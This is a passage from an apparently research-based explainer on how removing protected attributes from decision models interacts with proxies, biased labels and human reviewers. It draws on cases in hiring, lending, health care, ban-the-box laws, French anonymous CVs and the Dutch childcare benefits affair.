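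Adverse impact alone does not show that a model uses a proxy, because the same ratio can have different causes. People of different races may tend to play the games differently for reasons unrelated to the job. If a client's current employees were mostly white, the model would then reward the style of play more common among white people, much as Amazon's software rewarded CVs that resembled men's. Alternatively, the games may measure something the job requires, such as planning ability, and applicants of different races may have differed in it on average.

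Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether gameplay predicts race, whether the models' weights change when race is added, and whether the people the models recommend do better at the job. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality or of how well the models predicted performance.

The researchers also don't know what hiring managers did with the recommendations. The software recommended against 41.8% of applications. Managers probably never looked at most of these, since each position received an average of 2,404 applications.

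Applying elsewhere helped less than applicants might expect. Pymetrics reused each person's gameplay for 330 days, so its models tended to give the same person similar results. Forty-two of the models served more than one employer. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than chance would produce. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But in a simulation where people applied to a plausible range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' results had been independent.

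### Language models and CVs without names

Employers can ask a general-purpose language model to score or rank CVs. The usual way to test these models for bias is to change only the name on a CV. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), for example, uses 24,024 pairs of candidates for 6,006 real job postings. The candidates in each pair have the same education, work history, age and gender, but one has a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. This method isolates the effect of the name, but it can't detect proxies elsewhere in the CV because both candidates share them.

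Name tests of language models have produced mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, the models' hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, but the pattern depended on how the researchers worded the request. In another, with more than 750,000 requests, hiring and salary recommendations favoured names that sounded white and female. The paper also cites a test by Tonneau and colleagues, with 14.8 million requests, in which different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The size and direction of the measured bias depended on the cue, so a model that treats two names alike may still respond differently to a dialect or a hobby.

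In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on CVs that had no names. They wrote 100 neutral CVs for the Singapore job market and made 4,000 variants by adding languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities associated with one of four ethnic groups and with women or men. Each model chose between two candidates and scored candidates for a shortlist. The models identified the intended ethnicity and gender with high accuracy. Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped to reveal gender. The models favoured CVs with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

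*Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine models on 620 CVs without names. The models identified applicants' backgrounds perfectly from prominent cues and differed meaningfully only when the cues were faint. An employer comparing products on CVs full of obvious cues could therefore wrongly conclude that the products are all the same.

The researchers planted the cues in these tests, so the results show that models can pick them up but don't measure how often real CVs contain them. A language can also be a qualification. If the job involves Mandarin-speaking customers, a model should reward an applicant who speaks Mandarin, even though the language reveals ethnicity.

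No recruiters took part in these audits. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants almost exactly copied moderate bias modelled on real language models, which suggests that recruiters might do the same. In the work by Tan and colleagues, asking the models to explain their choices may have made the bias worse, so such explanations may not help recruiters resist it.

### Mortgages: better predictions or recovered race?

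A machine-learning model can predict mortgage defaults more accurately than an older statistical model, but the improvement may not benefit every group. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on US mortgage data. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated credit market, machine learning also widened the gap in interest rates between groups.

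Fuster and colleagues distinguish two possible causes. A flexible model may capture real patterns in risk that an older model missed, or it may infer a borrower's race from a combination of permitted features, which they call triangulation.

Suppose an older model gives everyone with a certain credit score a 5% chance of default. A new model also uses savings, and predicts an 8% chance for borrowers with that score and small savings and 3% for the rest. If 60% of Black borrowers and 35% of white borrowers with that score have small savings, the average prediction is now 6% for Black borrowers and 4.75% for white ones. The averages differ even though the model has not inferred anyone's race and small savings predict the same default rate for every borrower. In triangulation, by contrast, savings would have no effect of their own on default, and the model would use them only because they indicate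 race.

Giving the older model each borrower's race can help separate the causes. If the new model's advantage came mainly from inferring race, the older model should then largely catch up. Fuster and colleagues attribute the wider gap in interest rates mainly to the new model's greater flexibility. Removing proxies would therefore do little to close the gap, and a loan officer checking individual predictions would find them more accurate than before. The gap could still be unfair, because past discrimination may help explain why one group has smaller savings.

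Prices can also differ for reasons unrelated to risk. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) studied US mortgages that were either bought and packaged into securities by government-sponsored companies or insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Since these bodies take on most of the risk of default, lenders have little risk-related reason to charge similar borrowers different rates. Yet Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than white borrowers with equivalent risk, a total of over $450 million extra a year. The gap was largest in neighbourhoods with many minority residents.

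Bartlett and colleagues also compared fintech lenders, which process applications online, with other lenders. The gaps were similar on loans that the government-sponsored companies bought, but fintech lenders had smaller gaps on FHA loans in some years. So prejudice among loan officers who meet their customers can't be the whole explanation. The neighbourhood pattern would fit lenders charging more where borrowers have fewer alternatives or compare fewer offers. A borrower's neighbourhood would then help lenders predict whether the borrower will accept a higher price, but not whether they can repay.

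### Consumer loans: when the proxies are too weak

Removing gender from a model's inputs can make women look like worse credit risks, just as it can make them look more likely to reoffend. In INSEAD Knowledge's example, a woman with three years of work experience is as good a risk as a man with five. Because about 80% of past borrowers are men, a model without gender data rejects everyone with three years of experience, including the creditworthy women.

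In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) simulated three legal regimes using a large public dataset from Home Credit, an international consumer lender. The first lets lenders collect and use gender, the second lets them collect it but not use it in individual decisions, and the third forbids both. US rules for this kind of credit are of the third type. Excluding gender increased discrimination nearly 2.8 times and reduced profit by about 0.25%.

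"Discrimination" here is based on the share of approved applicants of each gender who deserved approval. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender may have demanded more of the women. But the gap can also arise when the lender applies the same standard to both. For example, if a lender approves everyone whose true risk is below 10%, and women are more often extremely safe borrowers, approved women will default less than approved men. The 2.8 is also a multiple, so it does not show how large the original gap was.

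Omitted-variable bias explained the effect in traditional statistical models. In the machine-learning models, Kelley and colleagues traced it to the training procedure, which constructed and selected different features when gender was removed. The machine-learning models still discriminated less than the traditional ones.

One remedy was to train the model on data with fewer men or more women. In the example, women then count for more in the average for applicants with three years of experience, so the model approves the creditworthy women but also some men who are poor risks. Another remedy was to train a second model to guess applicants' gender from their other features, in a country that allows it. The guesses were up to 91% accurate, and using them cut discrimination by almost 70% while raising profit by 0.15%. The proxies helped women in this case because they restored information lost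 by deleting gender from the data.

Lenders increasingly supplement the traditional credit record with other information, known as "alternative data". In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a US online platform that used both. They analysed 79,251 personal loans from 2019 and had access to every feature in the platform's risk model. Software decided all approvals and prices without human involvement.

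Their test assumes that if a lender prices loans correctly for risk, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable, so higher profits from one group suggest that the lender overcharged it. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year, compared with 8.3% for men, so women were paying too much relative to their risk. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with between 8.3% and 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, so Black borrowers were paying too little relative to theirs.

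Coots and colleagues looked for explanations other than bias. The platform's policy of seeking higher returns on riskier loans does not seem to explain the gaps, because Black and male borrowers were among the riskiest groups and the policy should have made their loans more profitable. A simulation in which everyone accepted the first offer produced similar gaps, which suggests that they did not arise because men and Black borrowers were better at rejecting bad offers.

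The cause seems to have been the risk model. The platform withheld its own scores, so the researchers built a model from the same features, without gender or race. It slightly overestimated women's risk of default and clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk. When they added gender and race, the predictions matched the actual default rates for every group. With this model, approvals would have risen by 1.5 percentage points for women and fallen by 3 points for Black applicants, and the average interest rate for Black applicants would have risen by 0.8 points.

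The proxies at Amazon did harm because they revealed gender, whereas the features in the loan data revealed too little about borrowers. Adding features does not guarantee accurate predictions for either group, because the new ones may still miss whatever makes the groups differ, such as whether a borrower has relatives who can help in a bad month.

These results don't contradict the mortgage study, which Robert Bartlett also worked on. The two studies found very different outcomes for Black borrowers, but they covered different loans and lenders and adjusted for risk in different ways. The audit is also limited because the platform inferred race and gender from names and addresses, and because the profit test covers only people who received loans. A lender that turned away creditworthy Black applicants but correctly priced the loans it made would pass the test.

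### When the label is the proxy

US health systems use software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care, such as closer monitoring of their illnesses. In 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a widely used program of this kind that did not use race as an input. The study's data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine.

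The software calculated each patient's risk score by predicting how much their care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But because access to care was unequal, the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

Suppose two patients each have five chronic conditions. One has good access to care and will cost \$10,000 next year, while the other will cost \$8,000 because appointments are harder to get. A model that uses cost to measure need will rank the second patient as less in need, even if it predicts both costs exactly. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study that revisits the case, notes that the software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so the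 fault lay in the choice of cost as the label.

Adding race and gender corrected the predictions in the consumer loans, but a similar remedy could make the health care ranking less fair, because race would help a model of health costs predict the lower spending on Black patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the health care case to study how the choice of inputs matters when the label is biased. Other accurate inputs can also make the ranking less fair. If living far from a clinic reduces people's spending but not their illness, adding distance makes the model better at predicting cost but worse at predicting need.

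Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Selection rates alone can mislead. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so even at 17.7% they were about one and a half times as likely as white patients to qualify, which would have satisfied the four-fifths rule. The bias became visible only when the researchers compared patients' actual health.

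Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* recounts that the software's manufacturer confirmed the finding on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted costs with the number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Hospitals may be able to choose a better label with far fewer records. The 2025 study compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels in a sample of 1,024 patients, with equal numbers of Black and white people. It reports that a sample of that size is enough to identify the least biased of the three.

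The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the extra-care programme and asked primary care doctors to consider others with above-average scores. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the doctors may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect too little past treatment. It also cautions that the findings come from one programme at one medical centre.

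### Comparing the cases

| Case | Left out of the inputs | What disadvantaged the group | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's CV tool | Names, gender | Words and colleges on the CV, and training on CVs mostly from men | Resemblance to past candidates or employees |
| Game-based screening (Bommasani and colleagues) | Names, race | Unknown | Resemblance to current employees |
| Language models (Tan and colleagues) | Names | Languages, hobbies and activities | Suitability for the job, in the model's estimate |
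| Mortgage default (Fuster and colleagues) | Race | Mainly more flexible use of ordinary risk factors | Default |
| Consumer loans (Kelley and colleagues; Coots and colleagues) | Gender, and in the audit also race | Features too weak to show women's lower risk | Default, but less accurately for women |
| Extra health care (Obermeyer and colleagues) | Race | Cost as the label | Spending, which understated Black patients' illness |

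An employer could have deleted the word "women's" from every CV, although the model might then have relied on subtler signs of gender. The consumer loan model already had too little information about women, so deleting inputs would have been the wrong approach. In the hospital, cost would have been an unfair measure of illness whatever inputs the model used. Someone who knows only that a model's results differ between groups can't tell which remedy to try.

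The chance that a reviewer would notice the problem also varied. The doctors were best placed to notice it because they could compare a patient's illnesses with the score. A recruiter who saw a CV with a low star rating could at least have wondered about the reason. A hiring manager who receives a red or green mark for someone's performance in online games has almost nothing to compare it with. The loan platform had no reviewer. The law also barred it from asking personal-loan applicants for their gender, so even its analysts had to guess gender from first names to find that women were paying too much.

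## Group-blind models with reviewers who can see the group

When a company removes a protected attribute from its model, the reviewer can usually still see it, as the professionals with the "fair" model could in the European Commission's experiment. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023) report in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* that hiding the group from the model can then leave a wider gap between groups in the final decisions than including it would.

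### How a mistaken belief survives

Suppose a recruiter has to estimate how men and women with identical CVs would score on a skills test. Men with this CV average 71 and women 69, so the true gap $m$ is 2 points. The recruiter believes the averages are 70 and 64, a gap $d$ of 6 points.

The software has test results for 100 past applicants with the same CV, half of them men. A group-blind model averages all the results and predicts 70 for everyone. The recruiter had expected an overall average of 67, so the prediction is a reason to think better of the applicants in general. But it doesn't show how large the gap between men and women is, because group averages of 71 and 69 give the same overall average as 73 and 67. The recruiter raises both estimates by the same amount, and the 6-point gap between them remains.

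A group-aware model averages men and women separately, predicting 71 for a man and 69 for a woman. The recruiter can now check each belief against data on that group. How far the recruiter moves depends on how much individual scores vary (their variance $v$), how unsure the recruiter is about each group's average (the variance $t$ of the recruiter's prior belief) and the number of past applicants $n$. The gap in the recruiter's estimates becomes

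$$\frac{v\,d+\frac{n}{2}\,t\,m}{v+\frac{n}{2}\,t}$$

With $v=100$, $t=4$ and $n=100$, this is $(600+400)/300$, or 3.33. The data get two thirds of the weight, so the recruiter moves two thirds of the way from 6 to 2.

The table gives the average result for each arrangement.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True averages | 71 | 69 | 2 |
| Recruiter without software | 70 | 64 | 6 |
| Recruiter with group-blind model | 72 | 66 | 6 |
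| Recruiter with group-aware model | 70.67 | 67.33 | 3.33 |
| Group-blind model alone | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Group-aware model alone | 71 | 69 | 2 |

The blind model produces the smaller gap if the software decides alone, but the group-aware model does if the recruiter decides. A recruiter who invites everyone with an estimate of 67 or more would invite the women when using the group-aware model but not when using the blind one.

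The group-aware model also makes the recruiter's estimates more accurate. With the blind model, the recruiter overestimates men by 1 point and underestimates women by 3, but with the group-aware model the errors fall to a third of a point for men and 1.67 points for women. In automated systems, using the group often makes predictions more accurate but widens the gap. Gillis and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this trade-off disappears when the software advises someone who overestimates a real difference between groups.

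### What the result depends on

The proof applies only when the reviewer believes the gap is larger than the data show. A recruiter who thought men and women did equally well would keep a gap of zero with the blind model, while the group-aware model would raise it to 1.33. An employer would therefore need to know something about its reviewers' beliefs before choosing between the models on this basis.

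The reviewer must also understand what the software left out. In the model, the recruiter knows that the 70 is an average for men and women together, and adjusts it for sex. A recruiter who mistook it for each group's own average would estimate 68 for women and 70 for men, a smaller gap than with the group-aware model. Reviewers who copy the recommendation, as many did in the experiments on automation bias, would produce the same gaps as the software alone. The case for giving the model group information is therefore strongest where reviewers make their own judgments.

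Even an honest reviewer may hold a belief too firmly for data to change it much. If $t$ is 0.04 instead of 4, the group-aware model narrows the gap only from 6 to 5.92. More data would eventually help this recruiter, but not one with a "dogmatic prior", Gillis and colleagues' term for a prior that rules out the truth in advance.

Biased labels can reverse the result. Suppose the software learns from managers' ratings instead of test scores, and the managers rate women so harshly that the recorded gap is 8 points when the true gap is still 2. The group-aware model then raises the recruiter's estimate of the gap from 6 points to $(600+1600)/300$, or 7.33. The recruiter is now more prejudiced and has figures to support the prejudice. The blind model would have left the estimate at 6.

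Information can correct a reviewer's false beliefs about a group, but not a dislike of it. A recruiter who knows that the true gap is 2 points but takes another 4 off every woman, out of a preference for male colleagues, will end up with a gap of 6 whichever model the employer uses. The 2023 paper leaves such preferences for later work. In the abstract of a more recent talk, Gillis (2025) describes a version that models preferences as well as beliefs, and concludes more cautiously that excluding group information may increase disparities "in certain contexts".

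Gillis and colleagues expect similar results when a company deletes a close proxy instead of the protected attribute, because this also makes the predictions less informative about real differences between groups.

Hiding the group does not always help when software acts alone, either. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) examines a hiring algorithm that gives a bonus to applicants whose characteristics are rare in its data, in order to gather evidence on how such people turn out. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24% of those it selected when its inputs included race, ethnicity and gender, and 14% when they did not. The share under human hiring was 10%. Without those inputs, the algorithm could not identify these applicants as members of groups that were rare in its data, so their bonuses shrank. The quality of the people selected also fell slightly.

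### Guessing other people's maths scores

Gillis and colleagues also tested their idea on 1,241 people recruited online, who made 14,248 guesses about others' scores on a six-question maths test. The scores came from 396 people who had taken the test for an earlier study. Participants saw each test-taker's gender, age and whether the person had a four-year college degree, and they earned more for accurate guesses.

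Participants also saw the average score of other test-takers, which stood in for the software. They were randomly assigned to see the average for everyone, for people in the test-taker's age range, or for people with the test-taker's age range and education. In half of the conditions the average covered both men and women, and in the other half it covered only people of the test-taker's gender. Before collecting the data, Gillis and colleagues registered the prediction that gender-specific averages would raise participants' guesses for women relative to men.

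The results, which the 2023 paper labels "preliminary and incomplete", fit the prediction. Participants who saw averages for men and women together guessed that men had done better. Those who saw gender-specific averages made statistically indistinguishable guesses for men and women. The women had actually done better, so even the participants who saw gender-specific averages underrated them.

The results above depend on how the researchers weighted the guesses. Women in the earlier study were less likely than men to have a degree, but the researchers had participants judge 12 women and 12 men matched on age and education, then reweighted the guesses to reflect the full group of test-takers. Without the reweighting, participants who saw the mixed averages rated women and men about equally. Gender-specific averages led participants to rate women higher, which was closer to the truth but widened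 the gap between women and men of the same age and education.

The theory assumes that the reviewer underrates women compared with otherwise identical men, but the participants did not do this. They seem to have misunderstood how education and age relate to maths scores for each gender, and in particular to have missed how well the older women with degrees had done. So the experiment supports the practical claim that group-specific information can correct people's estimates, but gives little support to the mechanism in the model. The gender-specific averages also made the guesses less fair, if fairness means treating people alike when they differ only in gender.

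Guessing a stranger's score from three facts also differs from judging someone with a full CV. *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Gender Discrimination* (Carlana et al., 2025) describes a trial in about 368 Italian middle schools, where the reviewers are teachers who know the pupils they judge. The trial tests ways to change teachers' advice on which kind of high school pupils should attend. When planning it, the researchers assumed that teachers recommend the scientific track to 55% of high-achieving boys but only 34% of high-achieving girls. One treatment tells teachers which pupils an algorithm expects to excel in that track. Another compares the gender balance of a teacher's recommendations with an algorithmic benchmark and lets the teacher revise them. The first treatment should work if the problem is false beliefs about individual pupils, while the second should do better if teachers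 notice their bias only when they see their recommendations together. The trial is due to end in February 2027.

### Ban the box

In the recruiter example, the belief about women mattered because the recruiter had no better information. Laws that keep employers from seeing facts about individual applicants can similarly lead them to rely on beliefs about groups, if they still know which group an applicant belongs to.

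More than 30 US states have adopted some form of "ban the box" law, named after the box on application forms that people tick if they have a criminal conviction. These laws delay the question until after the first interview in New Jersey, for example, and until after a conditional job offer in New York City. Supporters hope that an employer who has met an applicant will be less willing to reject them over a conviction. They also expected the laws to reduce unemployment among Black men, who are more likely than white men to have a record.

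Preventing employers from asking about criminal records could hurt Black applicants who don't have one. In a hypothetical pool, 20 of 100 Black applicants and 10 of 100 white applicants have a record. An employer that wants nobody with a record, and can ask, will consider 80 Black and 90 white applicants. If it can't ask, it may judge applicants by their group's average, which economists call statistical discrimination. It would then estimate that each Black applicant has an 80% chance of a clean record and each white applicant a 90% chance. If it requires at least an 85% chance, it will consider all the white applicants, including the 10 with a record, and none of the Black applicants. The 80 Black applicants without a record lose the most, because the employer would have considered them if it could ask.

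Agan and Starr (2018) tested this in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* by sending about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect in 2015. They randomly varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction and whether his name was distinctively Black or white. To account for other changes over the same months, they used employers that had never asked about convictions and so were not affected by the laws.

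Employers that asked about criminal records called back applicants without a record 63% more often than applicants with one. Before the laws, white applicants to these employers got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. Afterwards they got 43% more. In the paper's earlier draft, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016), the gap grew by about 4 percentage points, compared with an average callback rate of 10.6% for Black applicants at the time. The draft found some evidence that, as in the invented case, Black applicants without records lost callbacks and white applicants with records gained them.

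Agan and Starr think employers were acting on "exaggerated impressions" of how far conviction rates differ by race. If so, the employers resembled the recruiter who believes the gap is 6 when it is 2. The practice would have been illegal even if their beliefs had been accurate, because US law forbids employers to reject someone based on a generalisation about their race.

It is much less clear whether ban-the-box laws reduced Black men's employment. Economists Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen compared places that adopted the laws at different times. According to UVA Today's *Unintended Consequences*, they found that among young men without a college degree, the chance of being employed fell by 3.4 percentage points for Black men and 2.3 points for Hispanic men. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Do ban-the-box policies increase racial discrimination in hiring?* reports that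 some critics of the laws called for their repeal, while the National Employment Law Project published a critique of the research.

Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, found that Doleac and Hansen had miscoded some of the laws. After correcting the errors, they got a similar estimate from the Current Population Survey but found no significant effect on employment in the American Community Survey, even though its much larger sample should make an effect of that size easier to detect. They could not fully explain why the results from the two government surveys differed.

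Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the Current Population Survey analysis to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. From 2004 to 2019, they found no significant effect on the employment of young Black men without degrees. For the years up to 2014, they found a fall of 3 to 4 percentage points, much as Doleac and Hansen had, but it came mainly from laws that applied only to state government jobs. Those laws cover too few jobs to plausibly explain a fall that large, so Kaestner and Wang suspect the early result is spurious. They also cite a survey in Minneapolis–St Paul in which 21% of businesses still had the criminal-record question on their forms in 2016, despite the law.

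These studies measured employment rather than callbacks, so they don't refute Agan and Starr. A man who gets no callback from one employer may find work at another, and a law that many employers ignore will have little effect on employment across a state. The callback experiment is better evidence of how a person screening applications reacts when a fact disappears from the form. However, it covers entry-level jobs in two places, and the researchers could not randomly assign which employers had the box.

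The overall effect on a group also depends on how many of its members gain. The 2016 draft describes Finlay's research on states that made criminal records easier to look up. Black people without records did better there, as statistical discrimination theory predicts. But the net effect on young Black men's employment seems to have been negative, probably because those with records lost more than the others gained.

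### Anonymous CVs in France

French employers in a trial of anonymous CVs lost the opposite kind of information. They could see an applicant's education and work history, but not who the applicant was.

A French law of 2006 required firms with more than 50 employees to recruit from anonymous CVs, but the government never issued the regulations needed to enforce it. According to *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, a case study by the randomised-trial research centre J-PAL, the state employment agency instead offered anonymous CVs as a voluntary service. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated this service.

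For each vacancy, an agent at the employment agency picked applicants with suitable skills. A random draw decided whether the firm received their ordinary CVs or versions without the name, address, gender, nationality, photo, age, marital status and number of children. Minority candidates were those who were born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood.

The interview rate for minority candidates was 2.4 percentage points below the rate for other candidates when CVs were ordinary, and 13 points below when they were anonymous. J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* reports that the gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. The firms held as many interviews and made as many offers as before, so minority candidates lost places to other candidates.

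Part of the explanation is that firms chose whether to take part. About 62% of those invited did, and they were friendlier to minority candidates than the firms that declined. When they could see who the applicants were, they were twice as likely to interview minority candidates. They were also more forgiving of gaps in minority candidates' work histories. Such gaps were more common among these candidates, perhaps because they had more trouble finding work. When CVs were anonymous, the firms couldn't tell which gaps belonged to minority candidates, so they could no longer make allowances for them.

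The French firms and the US employers went wrong in different ways. The US employers used the applicant's race to guess at a conviction record they didn't have, while the French firms knew about the gap in the work history but lacked the background that might have explained it.

The French government dropped the policy in 2015, partly because of these results. The trial offered limited support for that decision because the firms in it had volunteered. Firms that discriminate had good reason to stay out, and a compulsory scheme would have included them.

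### When anonymising helps

Whether anonymous applications help minority applicants depends on what recruiters do when they can see the names. Suppose that, with names hidden, two firms would each invite 30% of majority applicants and 27% of minority applicants, because minority CVs contain more employment gaps. With names visible, both firms still invite 30% of majority applicants, but the first discriminates and invites 15% of minority applicants, while the second tries to increase diversity and invites 33%. Hiding the names narrows the first firm's gap from 15 points to 3. At the second firm, it turns a 3-point advantage for minority applicants into a 3-point disadvantage. A voluntary anonymous application scheme will tend to attract firms like the second.

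IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review of trials in six countries, supports this account. In most trials, minority applicants got as many callbacks as comparable majority applicants when applications were anonymous. Results in Germany varied with the eight participating organisations' previous practices. At a European economics institute that had been trying to recruit more women, anonymity reduced the number of women invited. Because studies in many countries have found substantial hiring discrimination, the review concludes that anonymous applications should usually improve minority applicants' chances of an interview.

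Anonymised CVs can still contain proxies for the group, such as a period of maternity leave or fluency in a foreign language, just as a model's inputs can. The German trial compared several methods of anonymising applications. Blacking out details by hand was slow, costly and prone to mistakes, while a standard form that left them out from the start worked well.

Anonymity can also temporarily fix the problem that Gillis and colleagues describe. A recruiter who doesn't know an applicant's gender cannot apply the 6-point gap, and with the blind model would give every applicant the same estimate of 69. But the recruiter still believes the gap exists and can apply it when the applicant comes in for an interview. In two Dutch trials in one city's administration, minority and majority candidates received job offers at similar rates with or without names on the applications, which suggests that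 there was little discrimination at the job-offer stage. In Gothenburg, Sweden, anonymous applications led to more job offers for women but not for migrants.

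## Why bias is hard to see in a single case

A reviewer usually decides about one applicant at a time, but a gap between groups appears only when someone adds up many decisions. A recruiter can have a plausible reason for every rejection and still reject too many women.

### A gap exists only in the totals

Suppose 100 women and 100 men with equally good qualifications apply for similar jobs, and a recruiter invites 30 of the women and 40 of the men to interview. If the recruiter had invited women at the same rate as men, ten more women would have got an interview, but nobody can say which ten. Each rejected woman's file contains something that could justify a rejection, such as a short stay in the last job or a vague covering letter, and so do the files of many men the recruiter invited. A manager who checks the rejected women's files one by one will find all 70 rejections defensible.

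A small number of decisions isn't enough to show whether a reviewer is biased either. If an unbiased recruiter assesses 100 men and 100 women, the two groups' selection rates will differ by 10 percentage points or more about 14% of the time by chance. With 200 of each, this would happen about 4% of the time. Many reviewers never handle that many comparable cases, so they can't reliably detect bias in their own decisions even if they keep count.

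Researchers can test software more directly, because they can run it again on the same application with a few details changed. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 anonymised CVs. The versions had identical work histories, education and skills, but different names, pronouns and descriptive words, such as "technical" for the man and "understanding" for the woman. Five language models estimated a salary for each version. The average estimate was between 0.98% and 2.82% higher for the male versions, depending on the model and its assigned recruiting role.

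For an individual CV, however, the difference could be in either direction, so a recruiter who compared the two estimates for one applicant might conclude that the model favoured women.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters and made many of them repay large sums. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that, from 2013, the authority used a model to score the risk that an application was wrong or fraudulent. A civil servant manually reviewed the high-scoring applications but received no information about why the model had scored them highly.

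The model used nationality directly rather than through a proxy. One of its many inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and not being one raised the risk score. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It also objected to two practices outside the model: the tax authority had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and had used applicants' nationality when looking for organised fraud.

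Even a fair-minded civil servant could not have corrected the model's bias by reviewing the files it flagged. Suppose one application in five contains a small mistake, whatever the applicant's nationality, and the model flags 10% of non-Dutch applicants and 2% of Dutch applicants for review. If each group has 1,000 applicants, the civil servant finds mistakes in 20 of the 100 non-Dutch files and 4 of the 20 Dutch files. Every mistake is real, and the share of files with a mistake is the same in both groups, but non-Dutch applicants are five times as likely to face a penalty. Someone would have to check files the model had not flagged to discover that it was no better than chance at finding mistakes.

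In the real affair, selection had far worse consequences because the authority often demanded the whole benefit back over a minor error.

### What an explanation shows when the attribute is gone

An employer can give its reviewers an explanation of each score, which the Dutch civil servants lacked. This is usually a feature explanation, which lists the facts that raised or lowered the score, often with the size of each effect. If the company has deleted the protected attribute, the list can't contain it, and any proxy appears as an ordinary reason. In the example of district N, an accurate explanation would show that the applicant's address lowered the score by 12 points. To recognise the problem, the reviewer would have to know who lives in N and that managers had underrated them.

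Sonna and Grastien give an example from the German credit data. Their method looks for a minimal set of facts that guarantees the model's decision. For one successful applicant, a man they call Yahya, the set consists of his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, his wish to buy a car and his being single. It does not mention gender, but the dataset contains no single women who wanted a car loan, so the explanation can apply only to men.

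Sonna and Grastien also prove that where such a proxy exists, two models can make the same decision about every real person even though only one uses gender. So an explanation could include gender for one model and not the other. But they go too far when they say that Yahya got his good rating primarily because of his gender. Women with equally good prospects may qualify through a different set of facts, and his explanation alone can't show whether they do.

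### How explanations change reviewers' decisions

People do react to explanations, but often not in the way an employer would hope. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people in the United States to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The loan records were real, but the researchers had added a gender or a college to each and trained models that were biased against women. One model used gender, and the other used the applicant's college, which was sometimes a women's college. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women.

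Some participants also saw a chart of how much each fact had counted for or against the applicant. When the chart showed gender, they were more likely to call the model unfair. When it showed the college, it did not significantly affect how fair they thought the model was. In both cases, participants who saw the chart approved fewer women than those who didn't.

The participants' written comments suggest how this happened in the college version. Without the chart, people relied on their own ideas about which colleges were good. With it, some expressed the model's bias as an opinion about education, writing that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college" and treating the co-educational colleges as good ones.

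After the first round, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model had failed the four-fifths rule, and told some of them which colleges had mostly female students. This led participants who had the chart to approve more women in the college version. But their decisions were not statistically significantly fairer than those of people who had seen neither the chart nor the warning. The warning seems mainly to have undone the harm from the chart. At least one participant was not persuaded by it, and wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

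Participants' decisions were consistently fairer than the model's own, so the experiment doesn't support removing the human. Participants with charts scored higher on accuracy, but this doesn't show that they judged applicants better. Because the researchers had assigned gender so that women were more often late payers, agreeing with the model's bias could count as accurate.

The same recommendation can also seem more or less fair depending on the explanation that comes with it. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) had 600 participants read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same recommendations. Six were wrong, and all six followed gender stereotypes by labeling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

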